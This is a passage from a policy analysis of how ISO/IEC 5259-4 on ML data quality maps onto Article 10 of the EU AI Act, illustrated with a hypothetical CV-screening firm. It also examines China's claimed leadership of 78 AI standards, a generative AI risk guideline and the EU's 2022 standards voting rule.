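| 10(2)(b) Collection, origin and original purpose | 7.4 acquisition, 9.3 data originator | Partial | Covers collection and origin, but has no heading for original purpose |
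| 10(2)(c) Preparation, including labelling | 7.5 preparation, 8 labelling | Full | Sets out the labelling process step by step |
| 10(2)(d) Assumptions about what the data measure | 8.4.2 labelling specifications | Partial | Defines the labels, but probably not what they stand for |
| 10(2)(e) Availability, quantity and suitability | 5 principles, 7.2, 7.3 | Full | The data should suit the task, and planning deals with what the firm needs |
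| 10(2)(f) Examination for harmful or illegal bias | 5 principles | Absent | Mentions only the organisation's own rules on fairness |
| 10(2)(g) Measures against bias | 6.4 and 7.5.9 improvement | Partial | Can correct a bias the firm has already found |
| 10(2)(h) Gaps that prevent compliance | 6.3 evaluation, 7.5.8 assessment | Partial | Reveals gaps in meeting the firm's requirements, which may differ from the Act's |
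| 10(3) Relevant data | 5 principles | Full | The data should be appropriate to the task |
| 10(3) Sufficiently representative data | 7.5.5 dataset composition | Partial | The measures are in Part 2 |
| 10(3) Data as complete and free of errors as possible | 7.5.8, 8.4.8 checking, 8.4.9 revision | Partial | Provides for checks, but the firm sets the target |
| 10(3) Appropriate statistical properties for the people affected | None | Absent | No heading for checks by group |
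| 10(4) Setting of use | None | Absent | A firm may include the location in its "specified context", but nothing prompts it to |
| 4a Conditions for using sensitive data | 7.5.10 de-identification | Partial | Covers one safeguard, but not whether the use is strictly necessary |

Part 4 fully matches three of the fourteen duties and does not address another three. Rating even the best match, on data preparation, as full is a little generous. The Act names six preparation operations, and Part 4's clause on machine learning has headings for only two, labelling and annotation. Cleaning and aggregation have headings only in the clause on analytics, though a firm would presumably clean its training data under "data quality improvement". Updating and enrichment have no headings.

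Part 4 meets the data collection requirement less well than one might expect because that requirement includes the original purpose of collection. An assessor would want to see that, before using applicants' CVs to train a model, the CV firm had recorded why the applicants sent them in. Part 4 mentions the rights of the people described in the data only in a note to a definition, and it has no corresponding step under any of its headings.

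The rating for bias is the least certain. The subclause on data quality improvement runs to about two pages, more than any other subclause on preparation, and could well explain how to rebalance a dataset. But using a general rebalancing technique would not show that the provider had looked for the harmful or illegal biases listed in Article 10. The outline of the draft European dataset standard that Davenport presented is far shorter than Part 4's contents list, yet it has two separate headings for removing bias, which suggests that the subject was given less weight in Part 4.

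A full match also means only that the subjects are the same. Because Part 4 consists mainly of recommendations, a firm could skip a step and still truthfully claim to have followed the standard.

### Whose requirements count?

Most of the partial matches arise because the ISO/IEC 5259 series measures data against the organisation's own requirements, while the AI Act protects people who had no part in setting them.

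Suppose the CV firm's clients have mostly hired young people, and the firm tells its labellers to label each CV with the decision a client would probably make. It sets a target of 98% agreement with the clients' real decisions and reaches it. By the standard's definition, the data is high quality. But an applicant aged 58 gets a "reject" label because clients used to turn down people of that age, and the model learns to reject them too. Article 10 requires the firm to examine whether this could lead to illegal discrimination, even if the clients are satisfied.

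A firm can partly remedy this problem by making the law one of its own requirements. The draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, similarly treats quality as characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, according to the October 2025 text that iTeh Standards reproduces. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where quality includes customers' expectations. A firm that used both EN 18286 and Part 4 could start from the Act and write a data requirement such as "the error rate for applicants over 55 must be no more than one percentage point above the rate for everyone else". It could then use Part 4's process to plan the check, carry it out and correct the labels.

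This is probably the best use of Part 4 under the AI Act. Its weakness is that the requirement comes from the firm's own reading of Article 10. If the firm should also have compared applicants with and without disabilities but did not think of it, its data could be deficient even if its records were flawless. An assessor would have to check the firm's reading of the law, which Part 4 does not help with.

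### What expert reviews say

The most authoritative reviews come from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. They cover ISO and IEC standards on AI in general, so applying their findings to Part 4 requires inference.

The earlier one, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), is fairly encouraging. It compared the standards that JTC 21 was then considering with the proposed Act, and found that the international standards already partly covered the Act's requirements and that planned European standards would deal with many of the remaining gaps. The table above shows roughly the same result, although the 2023 review predates both the final Act and the publication of Part 4.

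*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a later JRC brief published in 2024 after the Act entered into force, is stricter. It rules out a presumption of conformity for documents that contain only guidance and recommendations. Part 4's scope describes its content as guidance, so the Commission could hardly cite it unless the paywalled clauses contain requirements.

The brief also lists what a data standard for the Act would need beyond existing ISO and IEC work. The public text of Part 4 includes none of these additions. Most importantly, the standard should link data measures to risk management, so that providers choose them to address the risks they have identified to people's health, safety and rights, and not just to pursue the organisation's broader objectives. It should also give criteria for choosing quality metrics, specify what evidence shows that the choice was suitable,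 and cover data while the system is in operation.

For some other subjects, the JRC names international work that European standards could build on, such as a taxonomy for transparency and some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It names no such work for data, although Parts 1, 3 and 4 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series were already on sale. The brief gives its seven authors' views, which are not necessarily the Commission's, but a company would be unwise to ignore those views because the JRC helps the Commission with AI standards.

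*Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (CEN/CLC/TR 18115:2024), a technical report from CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21, reviews the data standards individually and relates them to Articles 10 and 15 of the Act. Its two-sentence entry on Part 4 repeats the standard's own scope almost word for word and does not say whether the standard satisfies Article 10. The entry on Part 2 is more useful because it says that part's measures meet needs such as representativeness and bias control. A diagram compares the quality aspects of Part 2 and another ISO/IEC standard with the Act to find requirements that still need harmonising. The report therefore makes a stronger case for using Part 2 to support Article 10 than for using Part 4.

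Little academic work addresses the question. Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis (2024), in *Mapping Data Governance Requirements Between the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC*, built a database that links concepts in the Act to requirements in the ISO/IEC 5259 series and records whether one satisfies the other. All six pairs in their summary of the results are partial matches. In four, the Act has "shall" where the series has "should".

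That agrees with the other reviews, but the pairs are odd. One matches human oversight (Article 14 of the Act) with the series' requirements for quality reports. Another matches reducing algorithmic bias with staff competence. The paper also describes one match as complete in the text but lists nearly the same match as partial in a table. Aiyankovil and colleagues left the evaluation of their method for later, and there is little in their results about Part 4 in particular.

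*Harmonizing AI Data Governance*, a shorter paper by Aiyankovil and Lewis, proposes a "profile" of the series, a version adapted to the Act in which "must" replaces "should" and each activity has a recorded link to a legal obligation. They worry that a company could follow the ISO guidance and still struggle to demonstrate compliance in an audit, which is plausible, though they describe no actual audit. The recorded links would help an assessor find the relevant material. Replacing "should" with "must" would help less, because a provider with poor rules can easily comply with a binding requirement such as "The provider must align its data process with its own rules on fairness."

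Binding language is not enough to align a standard with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned, according to the Substack writer adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also tests and certifies products, takes the most favourable view. It describes the ISO/IEC 5259 series, together with a standard on the data life cycle, as operational guidance for robust data governance, and links both to the Act's rules on bias. "Operational guidance" fairly describes what Part 4 offers on labelling, but for bias VDE's description fits Part 2 better.

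### Do European AI standards refer to the series?

China's wording would be entirely justified if a cited harmonised standard required companies to apply Part 4, which it would do through a normative reference. An informative reference, such as a bibliography entry, is only a suggestion for further reading.

EN 18286 is the only standard cited under the Act so far. Its October 2025 draft has no normative references, so any mention of the ISO/IEC 5259 series in that draft could only be informative. The final text may differ, but it is unlikely to add a binding reference to a guidance document. The draft's clause on data management is less than a page long. Two annexes show how the draft corresponds to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, but no annex does this for the ISO/IEC 5259 series.

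EN 18286 is indirectly connected to the ISO/IEC 5259 data quality series. It has an annex on ISO/IEC 42001, and Aiyankovil and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 refers to ISO/IEC 5259 in its proposed controls for data preparation and data quality. A company could follow these references from EN 18286 to the data quality series, but the annex is informative, so the company is not obliged to.

A reference in prEN 18284, the draft dataset standard, would matter more because that standard is meant to support Article 10. A search found no public copy of the draft. The June 2025 outline does not mention ISO/IEC 5259. The draft could still refer to Part 4, because an outline would not list every reference and the JRC expects the main European standards to refer to other documents in either way.

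The group drafting prEN 18284 knows the ISO/IEC 5259 series. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21's working group on engineering had voted on a proposal to adopt the series directly as European Standards, while its work on datasets and bias continued. The newsletter describes two other new projects, on quality management and conformity assessment, as answers to the Commission's request for standards, but it does not describe the series that way.

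The draft of EN 18286 has an Annex ZA, which shows the legal requirements that the standard aims to cover. In the European edition of Part 4 on the iTeh Standards site, CEN and CENELEC added only a foreword and an endorsement notice, but no Annex ZA. A company that wants to connect Part 4 with Article 10 therefore has to make its own table matching the two, and an assessor is free to disagree with it.

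### The case for China's wording

The best support for Fan Kefeng's phrase, "an important technical reference", is a list in the draft of EN 18286. It sets out the approaches a provider may select, alone or in combination, to comply with each essential requirement, including the one on data:

- harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal
- common specifications adopted by the Commission
- other standards
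- other technical specifications or solutions

EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 belongs under "other standards". A provider could follow the one cited standard for quality management, choose Part 4 as its approach to managing data, and record the choice. According to the draft, the law's essential requirements are also written to allow assessment without harmonised standards. On this reading, Fan is right and Part 4's lack of special legal status matters little, since engineers routinely use voluntary standards as evidence and a recognised method takes less explaining.

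But the same list would admit almost any serious method. The draft's example for the last category is a fall detector manufacturer that uses a solution it developed itself, based on a thorough risk assessment. Part 4 is at least known and available in 34 countries, while an assessor has to learn a private method from scratch. The two have the same legal standing, and the provider has to meet the requirement with whichever it chooses.

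Part 4 brings no presumption of conformity, so the firm must still persuade any authority that doubts its compliance. A Part 3 certificate from a testing company might make the firm's account more believable, but it would not remove this burden.

Fan said that the standard *had become* an important reference for compliance assessment in the EU, but "important" is harder to defend than "reference". The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so hardly any assessments under Article 10 could have taken place by November 2026. Companies may already use Part 4 in voluntary reviews or to prepare for the deadline, but Fan offered no figures on how many do. Such use would make it a reference in a looser sense.

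### What the CV firm could put in its file

Hiring tools need only internal control, so the CV firm's own staff would be the first to assess its data. A market surveillance authority might ask for the file later, perhaps after a complaint from a rejected applicant. The final draft of Part 4, also on the iTeh Standards site, lists the outcomes of the process, and the clause on labelling would add a few more records. An assessor could use most of them.

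| Record | What an assessor could learn from it | What the firm must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling specification | The instructions the labellers worked from | That "invite" is a reasonable sign of a suitable candidate |
| Data requirements, measures and targets | The criteria the firm chose in advance | That these criteria reflect Article 10 |
| Result of the check on 200 CVs | A rough error rate for the whole batch | The error rate for each group that matters |
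| Failure reports and corrections | That the firm found errors and dealt with them | That the remaining errors do not fall mainly on one group |
| Approval to use the data | Who accepted the dataset | That this person knew about its gaps |
| Strategy and advice on improving the process | How the firm manages data in general | Almost everything about this particular dataset |

Since these records are optional, two firms that follow Part 4 may have quite different files. The CV firm would do well to produce and date all the records, because a record from the time of the decision is more convincing than an explanation written after the complaint arrives.

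The firm's biggest problem would be the older applicants. Its random sample of 200 CVs contains only about ten from people over 55. Suppose the recruiter finds no errors at all among those ten. The highest error rate p that this result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is given by

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$$

so p is about 26%. In other words, a perfect result for the older applicants in the sample is compatible with wrong labels for a quarter of them. A separate sample of 200 older applicants with no errors would bring the figure below 2%. The firm could add this check to its Part 4 plan without difficulty, but it would have to think of it first.

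The firm would also need some evidence that Part 4 does not prompt it to collect. This includes a comparison of the people in the dataset with those likely to apply through the system, by age and other relevant characteristics, and a written examination of possible discrimination, preferably by somebody who knows employment law. If the firm wants to sell the tool in Germany, it should show that the data include enough German CVs or explain why CVs from elsewhere are good enough. The file also has to state why the CVs were originally collected.

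JTC 21's framework for AI conformity assessment, prEN 18285, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. The JRC wants this work to define how assessors apply the procedures and what competence they need. Until the framework is ready, two assessors could reasonably give different weight to the same Part 4 records.

Part 4 may be more useful between companies than between a company and an authority. If the CV firm hires a contractor in China to label its CVs, the firm remains responsible under the Act but depends on the contractor for much of the evidence. The contract could require the contractor to follow clause 8 and hand over its instructions, checking results and corrections. A Chinese labelling company that already works this way could supply these records to European customers, who need them whether or not the Commission ever cites the standard.

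## What are China's 78 AI standards, and what influence do they bring?

The 78 AI standards are international projects that Chinese organisations lead, or have led, in ISO and IEC. Some are finished and others are drafts or proposals, but SAMR did not say how many are in each group. Press reports and lists from ISO and SESEC name eleven published standards, though probably more have been published. Leading a project gives Chinese experts more say over its text than most other participants have, but using the finished standard is voluntary.

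### What the number counts

Sun Wei divided the 78 into two groups. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, leading companies and research institutes head 29 "foundational and common" projects, in areas such as data governance, human-computer interaction and security. The other 49 are for particular industries, and SAMR coordinates the 15 technical bodies that lead them. Xinhua does not name these bodies, but they may be Chinese committees like those in SESEC's *China's AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025), which cover subjects such as household appliances, transport and medical devices.

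The reports describe the work as *yanzhi*, roughly "research and development", which can refer to a project at any stage. The headlines used *zhiding*, "to draw up", and Economic Daily and People's Daily added "already", so a reader could easily conclude that the 78 standards had been published.

The examples in Economic Daily and Science and Technology Daily are in fact at very different stages:

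| Subject | Stage |
|---|---|
| City information models (data framework and functions) | Published |
| Predictive maintenance of industrial equipment, Part 1 | Published |
| Smart water management (two standards) | Published |
| Affective computing, or software that responds to emotion (several standards) | Final draft |
| AI in models of how a smart city operates | Approved as a project |
| Security of services that run large models | Proposal |
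| Interfaces for robots, and control by eye movement or muscle signals | Preliminary project |

BIS, India's national standards body, describes a preliminary project as a study that may lead to a proposal, so such a project may never produce a standard. It is unclear whether SAMR included these studies in the 78. If it did, the total includes standards that no committee has yet agreed to write.

The industrial projects include predictive maintenance, in which software uses data such as a machine's vibration or temperature to estimate when a part will fail, so that the factory can replace it beforehand. CCTV quotes Sun as calling Part 1 the first international standard on using AI to maintain industrial equipment. Chinese experts worked with colleagues from more than ten countries on this and related standards. The smart city project involves experts from 16 countries, but it was approved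 only recently, so it may be years before anybody can use it.

China initiated an ISO committee on innovative logistics and runs its secretariat. More than 30 countries take part. The committee may well bring China more influence than any single standard, since later proposals on the subject will probably go through it.

Economic Daily also mentions Chinese work in the International Telecommunication Union on evaluating foundation models and on AI systems with a physical body. An industry ministry official described that work separately, and SAMR's count seems to cover only ISO and IEC.

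### China's share of SC 42

A European count exists only for SC 42. In December 2025, SESEC reported that experts from China's AI committee had led the development of six published international standards and were leading five more in progress. The count is far below 78 because it excludes general standards from other committees and almost all the industrial ones.

ISO's June 2026 list of SC 42 documents contains 43 published and 49 unfinished ones, including amendments. One of the five Chinese-led projects, on making model training more efficient, had come out by then.

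| | All of SC 42 | Led by Chinese experts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 43 | 7 | 16% |
| Unfinished | 49 | 4 | 8% |
| Total | 92 | 11 | 12% |

The figure of four is a minimum, because it leaves out any Chinese-led project that started after SESEC's report. The overall share is close to the 13% that SESEC estimated in September 2025, when ten of the standards were Chinese-led.

A share of 12% is large for one country. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) gives the committee about 40 participating members, so an equal division would leave each with two or three of the 92 documents. But China also sends many people. Its 106 registered experts in 2025 were about 13% of the more than 800 in the business plan, so it leads roughly as many projects as its numbers would suggest. (Sun's newer figure of 155 counts registrations, and somebody who belongs to two working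 groups probably counts twice.)

It would be fairer to compare China with other active countries, such as the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. ISO's list does not show who led each document, so ranking the countries would require the names of all the editors. Most names are available only for the ISO/IEC 5259 series, in which South Korea led two of the six parts and China led one. Chinese experts convene two of SC 42's five main working groups, those on data and computational approaches. The United States holds the secretariat and, according to ISO, the chair until the end of 2027.

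Only two of the seven published documents, ISO/IEC 5259-4 and one on knowledge engineering, are full International Standards. Three are technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or agreement is incomplete. The other two are technical reports, which only provide information, so a company cannot conform to them. The best-known SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, is not on SESEC's list of Chinese-led work.

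Counting projects also counts some subjects twice. One of the three specifications covers measuring how well a model sorts items into classes. Its replacement, which covers more tasks and has both an American and a Chinese editor, is among the four unfinished projects. This can be confusing. SESEC's September 2025 slides give the correct number of published standards, six, but list two unfinished documents among them and omit ISO/IEC 5259-4.

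If all 11 SC 42 projects are among SAMR's 29 foundational ones, about 18 must come from other committees or have started since December 2025. The joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on user interfaces is a likely source, because SAMR named human-computer interaction as a priority and gave several examples related to it.

In their briefing on a November 2025 forum in Shanghai, the organisers said the city had "led or taken part in" 53 international AI standards. Taking part can mean sending one expert to a working group, so the 53 cannot be compared with the 78.

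### The standards China is translating

The second set of 78 consists of Chinese national standards on subjects such as AI agents, smart devices and machine vision. SAMR plans to translate them into 12 languages. According to 每经网, 15 foreign-language versions of AI standards were already available in November 2026, in English and languages such as Khmer and Lao. These versions cover subjects including large models and server performance testing.

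Translating the standards is meant to reduce certification costs for Chinese exporters. For example, a Cambodian university buying servers from a Chinese company may accept the existing test results instead of asking for another test if it can read the Chinese test method in Khmer.

A translated Chinese standard is still a national standard, and no foreign country has to vote on the translation, so it is a much weaker sign of international agreement than an ISO document. It could have more practical effect, however, in a country with few AI standards of its own, because buyers there need some method and may be able to read only one of those available.

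### The guideline on generative AI risks

SAMR gave the most prominence to a guideline on the risks of generative AI. It called this the first international standards proposal on governing the technology. The project's records are unusually good and show how a national proposal becomes a shared one.

The original proposal form is SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), dated April 2024. SAC, the Standardization Administration of China, is the country's member of ISO and operates under SAMR. The form names Qing An of Alibaba as project leader and has only an outline attached. SC 42 put the proposal to a formal vote from October 2024 to January 2025. The ballot version, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), keeps Qing An as project leader but lists the subcommittee itself as the proposer and Heather Benko of ANSI,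 the American secretariat, as the contact. According to its formal papers, this is an SC 42 project under a Chinese leader, and "China-led" is accurate only in that sense.

According to the proposal, two existing standards leave gaps. ISO/IEC 23894 describes how to manage AI risks in general but does not list the sources of risk particular to generative AI. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for AI systems but none specific to generative AI. Neither makes clear who should deal with each risk. The new document would set out what can go wrong at each stage of a system's life, who is responsible, and which controls to apply.

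Its list of risks includes help with chemical or biological weapons, invented facts, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and attacks through prompts. SAMR's examples in November 2026 were deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. Deepfakes are not on the list by name, though they would fit under harmful content. The closest entry to poisoning is about people giving a system misleading feedback to teach it to misbehave.

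SAMR's claim to be first is plausible if governance means managing the risks of generative AI. SC 42 was already working on an amendment to define generative AI when SAC made its proposal, but that amendment concerned terminology.

ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* is already past the proposal stage. It went out as a committee draft on 8 May 2026, and ISO still listed it at that stage in June. It was due to reach that stage in August 2025 and to be published in January 2027. If the delay of nearly nine months carries through, publication would slip to about October 2027. The result will be a technical specification, so the project may never produce a full International Standard.

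China is preparing a national standard on the same subject. At the December 2025 meeting, SESEC heard that the national standard's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international text and had borrowed its framework. But one of them said that the international text's technical content was unlikely to apply directly in China, and that the national version would differ too much to count even as a modified adoption. Many Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard first.

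Chinese experts lead the international text but expect to need a substantially different one at home, which suggests that leading an international project doesn't necessarily mean exporting domestic rules. They may have written the international version for a wider audience from the start, or other countries' comments may have moved it away from Chinese practice. In either case, the two documents are unlikely to impose the same rules.

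### The policies behind the programme

*China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, traces China's desire for a larger role in AI standards to a 2018 white paper from CESI. In older fields, Western countries had written most of the rules before China had much say. International work on AI standards had barely begun, and CESI saw an opportunity for China to become a leader if it acted quickly.

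The main policy document today is the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which China's industry ministry (MIIT) issued with other agencies. An aim stated in the Chinese text is to seize early opportunities in the development of the AI industry. The targets for 2026 were more than 50 new national and industry standards and participation in more than 20 international ones.

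SAMR's figure of 78 is almost four times that international target, and leading a standard is harder than taking part in one. China may have done far better than it planned, but SAMR is probably also counting more widely than the 2024 guidelines did, especially in industrial fields, since SESEC found only 11 Chinese-led projects in SC 42 eleven months before the announcement.

Two later policies have similar aims. In July 2025, China published a global action plan for AI governance that calls for agreement on standards through ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. In August, the State Council launched the "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70% penetration for new smart devices, agents and other applications by 2027. China needs standards for using AI in its factories, cities and water systems, which helps explain why 49 of the 78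 standards are for particular industries.

A standard for preparing data would also be useful to CESI within China, even if nobody abroad used it. Yang Lei of CESI told the December 2025 meeting that general-purpose models made in China relied largely on high-quality datasets from abroad, and that good Chinese data was relatively scarce.

Zhu describes the Chinese approach as "state-guided but enterprise-led". The state sets priorities, creates committees and publishes the results, while companies and research institutes do most of the drafting. iFLYTEK and Alibaba, the two most visible companies in this history, fit that description. iFLYTEK helped propose ISO/IEC 5259-4, and Alibaba leads the work on generative AI risks. In 2017, the government named both to what Zhu calls the national AI team, a group of companies that build shared platforms for smaller firms. This makes it hard to separate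 a company's interest from the state's, and the two may often not conflict.

China also adopts many international standards. China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026) reports that, according to SAMR, the country's rate of converting international standards into domestic ones has reached 88.9% across all subjects. This gives China a practical reason to influence international standards early, because many of them will later become its own.

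### What a country gains by leading a standard

Zhu gives three reasons why governments compete over AI standards: a common standard makes products compatible and cuts costs, a law may later require compliance with it, and whoever leads its development can promote their own values and technical preferences. These arguments are reasonable, but they are based on how standards work in general, not on the measured benefits of any AI standard.

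Data labelling illustrates the saving for home firms. If a Chinese contractor already follows the order of work in clause 8 of Part 4, it can accept a contract that requires the clause without changing its process. A competitor with a different process would have to rewrite its instructions and retrain its staff. The advantage is probably small here, since most competent labelling companies follow similar steps. It would be larger for a standard that fixes a data format or a test method, because a company may have to redesign its product to comply.

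Another benefit is early knowledge. The work on Part 4 took almost four years, and members of the working group knew roughly what the standard would contain long before it went on sale. Everyone who takes part gains this advantage over companies that stay away, so a German or Indian company with an expert in the group would have known nearly as much as iFLYTEK.

Control over definitions may be the most lasting form of influence. Many of the differences between Part 4 and the AI Act come from how the series defines data quality, which is strong evidence that whoever defines the terms can shape the later work that uses them. But that definition is in Part 1, which South Korea led, so Chinese experts had to work within terms set by others.

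Market access depends on how regulators use a standard. A law that required Part 4 would give companies already using it a head start, but the AI Act does not require it, and an EU assessor can accept another method. China could gain more in countries that copy international standards directly into their rules.

### Why the influence may be small

China has a single vote in SC 42, so a standard that visibly favoured Chinese companies could pass only if many of their competitors' governments and industries overlooked the bias. The more Chinese experts compromise to win other countries' votes, the less the finished standard reflects their original aims. Leadership is therefore most valuable on subjects that other countries care little about, because the editor meets few objections, but those subjects tend to have the least at stake.

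Even a successful standard may go unused. The figure of 78 counts projects and doesn't show how many companies apply the results. Certificates, contracts or laws that refer to a standard would be better evidence of influence. Fan tried to provide such evidence in his statement about Europe, but European bodies had adopted the standard he chose as part of a series, without giving it legal force.

Targets could also reward quantity. If an agency reports the number of standards its country leads, a technical report counts as much as a requirement that every manufacturer must meet. Splitting a subject into several parts also raises the count. Nothing suggests that China has split standards in SC 42 to raise its count, and many countries split large standards for good reasons, but the total would be the same either way.

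The most likely effect is modest and builds up over time. People who have edited one standard know the procedures, the other experts and the weak points of the text, so they are natural candidates to edit the next. China's two convenors in SC 42 probably give it more influence than most of the documents in the count.

### Western concerns and the Chinese reply

European concern is mainly about values. Zhu expects the EU to resist norms from China that it considers incompatible with its own. As an example, Zhu cites a Chinese national standard on the security of generative AI, whose list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". If an international standard contained such a rule, European bodies would have good reason to reject it.

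But that rule is in a domestic standard, and the public scope of the international guideline has nothing like it. The public text of ISO/IEC 5259-4 also contains no distinctively Chinese political requirement. The standard is weak on discrimination because it leaves so much to the organisation, an approach many Western companies would be quite comfortable with.

The American government put the concern more strongly in its 2023 strategy on standards for critical and emerging technologies, warning that strategic competitors were trying to use international standards to advance military-industrial policies and autocratic aims. The worry is reasonable for committees in which one government can direct many votes. It applies less to SC 42, where each country has one vote and an American has been chair from the beginning. The United States could still lose influence there by sending fewer experts,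 whatever the voting rules.

Chinese officials describe their standards as a service to others. Xinhua reported in English that China is turning its industrial practices and innovations into "global public goods". In economics, a public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that remains fully available to others when one person uses it. A thousand companies can follow the same standard without using it up, but access to Part 4 is partly restricted because ISO sells it and protects its copyright. People who never buy the document, such as a customer whose suppliers all keep the same records, can still benefit from a common method.

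The phrase also leaves out the benefit to China, though the 2024 guidelines openly mention seizing early opportunities. The two aims are compatible, because a country, like a company, may help its competitors by sharing a useful method and still gain the most from it. The test of the Chinese claim is whether Chinese editors accept changes that make a standard better for others but less convenient for China. The generative AI guideline may be an example, if its text has moved away from what China needs.

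Europe promotes its standards too. The European Commission is the main funder of SESEC, whose listed tasks include promoting European and international standards in China and "technical lobbying". Siemens helped develop two Chinese national standards on large models and was the only foreign company involved. Europeans can object to particular Chinese proposals, but it would be odd for them to object to seeking influence through standards.

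Zhu also feared that national rivalry would weaken ISO and IEC, as governments turned to bilateral talks and new international agreements. SC 42 shows no sign of this yet. Between September 2024 and June 2026, its published documents rose from 32 to 43 and its active projects from 44 to 49.

### The EU's 2022 voting rule

The EU has protected the standards that support its laws by controlling who takes the final decisions. Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, adopted in December 2022, applies when the Commission asks a European standards organisation for a standard. Only the national standards bodies of EU and EEA countries may then decide:

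- whether to accept or refuse the Commission's request
- whether to start the new projects needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards

The rule was aimed mostly at ETSI, the European organisation for telecommunications standards. Companies, including the European subsidiaries of foreign groups, are members of ETSI and can vote there directly. The Commission objected that some multinationals had gained more votes than bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. ETSI's members include Chinese and American companies, and the rule applies equally to both.

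The effect is different in CEN and CENELEC, where only national bodies vote and China has never had a vote. Instead, the five members from outside the EU and the EEA lose influence, because their votes no longer affect the outcome on requested standards. When prEN 18284, the dataset standard for the AI Act, comes up for adoption, the British body can comment but cannot help to pass or block it.

The special voting rule does not restrict who can take part in drafting. A Chinese company with a subsidiary in Germany can try to join the German committee that follows JTC 21, where its expert may persuade the other members. Chinese experts can also shape an international text in SC 42 that CEN and CENELEC later adopt. ISO/IEC 5259-4 reached Europe this way. The Commission had apparently not requested it, so the rule did not apply.

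The process would be harder if the Commission wanted a future edition of Part 4 to support the AI Act. Only the EU and EEA bodies would decide whether to adopt it, and the Commission would assess the text before citing it. Even if Chinese experts wrote most of that edition, they would have no vote on whether it gained legal effect in the EU.
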